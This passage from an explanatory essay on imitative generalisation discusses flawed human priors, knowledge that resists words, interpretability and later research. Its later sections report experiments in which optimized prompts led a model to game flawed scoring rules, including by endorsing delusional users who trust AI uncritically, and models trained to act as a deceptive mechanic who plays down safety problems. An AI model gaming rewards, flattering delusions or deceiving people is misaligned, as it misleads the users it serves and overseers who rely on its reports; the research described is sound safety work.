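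In a comment on *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Irving saw two remaining routes to safety. Estimates based on small groups of statements might be accurate enough to stay within a safety margin. Alternatively, researchers might find a reliable way to extract a model's knowledge, then let it act only on knowledge that people can interpret.

### When people's priors are worse

People are often bad at judging how plausible a claim is, which is one reason they need science. Defenders of the proposal reply that people can get help from AI with these judgments, and can adopt the network's prior if they conclude it is better than their own. This works only if they can tell when the network's prior is better, and they have the same difficulty doing so as a novice choosing between experts.

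Data can also correct a bad human prior, as the 420 photographs would have done. But the proposal is meant for cases where the new questions differ from the old ones, and there the data may not help. The neonatal nurses relied on a few signs of infection that were the opposite of the signs in adults. People who knew only adult medicine would probably give a rule containing those signs a very low prior. Enough records of infants would overcome that prior. But if *D* contained only adults, the search would reject the rule, and the *z* it produced would mislead everyone who used it on infants.

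The formula also assumes that people share a single prior. The Swedish judges in Dahlman's survey disagreed about whether a previous conviction makes guilt more likely, so a *z* that included that generalization would get a different score depending on which judge supplied the prior. The judges could still see which sentence in *z* they disagreed about.

### Knowledge that has no readable form

Barnes thought the biggest problem with a written *z* was that language may not convey some kinds of knowledge efficiently. It is probably much easier to teach someone to recognize a dog breed by showing them examples than by describing it. Diagrams would help with dogs, because people are good at seeing, but it's unclear what would help someone understand instructions about how proteins fold. A network's knowledge of proteins may also be hard to put into words.

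Her alternative is to let *z* be a neural network with notes on what its parts do. A blind person labeling photographs from written instructions would need to work through each photograph pixel by pixel. The task would be manageable with a network that detected floppy ears, a tail or a fluffy coat, and nobody would need to describe how the network recognizes an ear.

But the notes might be wrong. Someone could label the part that detects snow as a husky detector, and notes with that label would do just as well on *D*. People would have to look inside the network, notice that this part responds to snow and ignores ears and tails, and give that *z* a low prior.

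Christiano later moved towards this version. About a year after his original proposal, he wrote that *z* would have to reflect something like the structure of the network itself. In 2022, Irving thought *z* would probably be the network's weights, the numbers it learns in training. If so, the proposal depends on how well people can interpret those weights.

Barnes noted the similarity to Microscope AI, Chris Olah's idea of studying a trained network to extract the knowledge in it without using the network directly. The team that built OpenAI Microscope, a collection of images showing what the parts of several vision networks respond to, learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart. This is encouraging, but dog breeds are an easy case, and Barnes could not say whether such tools would let people use all the knowledge in a network.

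### What researchers have tried since

Very little work has followed directly. No published experiment seems to run the whole procedure, with people supplying both the prior and the predictions. Barnes admitted in 2021 that nobody had a version that seemed likely to work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, accepts that an AI may have good reasons it cannot put into words, and lists imitative generalisation as one option. It gives priority to debate because improving human oversight seemed more promising than controlling how networks generalise.

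The closest experiments store what a model learns in its instructions instead of its weights. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, had one language model repeatedly rewrite the instructions of another to earn a higher score. They deliberately used flawed scoring rules. One rewarded the model for agreeing with delusional ideas, but only when the user trusted AI uncritically. The resulting instructions told the model to check the user's history and then confirm or debunk the idea.

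Instructions that led to frequent cheating usually described it openly, more often than did the written reasoning of models that had learned to cheat through changes to their weights. But in most of these runs, the researchers had told the rewriting model to look for ways to cheat. When another model deleted the passages about cheating, cheating became less common and performance on the intended task improved.

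These results support the hope that people could inspect and correct a readable *z*, but they also show that using one might mean lower scores. In two of the three settings, no set of instructions fully matched the scores of models whose weights had changed. *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, a post about an earlier version of the work, suggests that some strategies may be inherently hard to express in words.

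Readable text can also affect a model in ways a reader would not expect. Even after the main instruction to cheat was gone, advice to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance" could still lead the model to endorse users' delusions. A human *z* would be less exposed to this problem, since people would have to make the predictions themselves. Biddulph and Carroll's search also had no equivalent of *P*(*z*), so it never favoured instructions that people would find plausible.

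Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) included a prior in *BayesPrompt*. They searched for questions that would lead a language model to a given answer, and scored each question by adding the log of its prior probability to the log probability of the answer given the question. Without the prior, the search produced gibberish that made the model more confident in the answer than the original question did. With the prior and a suitable search method, the questions became readable, though the model's confidence in the answer fell slightly. But the prior came from a small language model and measured how natural a question sounded, so fluent text could score well even if it was false.

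Other researchers train models to describe what they have learned. In 2026, Anthropic reported doing this with "introspection adapters", which are small additions to a model. The researchers trained models to have known behaviours, such as acting like a deceptive car mechanic who plays down safety problems, then trained one adapter to make all of these models report their behaviours. They could check the reports because they had chosen the behaviours themselves. They could not check reports in this way for knowledge that a model had picked up without their noticing.

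*Teaching Teachers How to Teach* (2025) proposes rewarding a model for explanations that help a student learn. This reward is close to the second term of Barnes's formula, since an explanation scores well only if it improves someone else's answers. The reward has no term for whether people find the explanation plausible, so the model could teach the snow rule and receive the full reward on every photograph in *D*.
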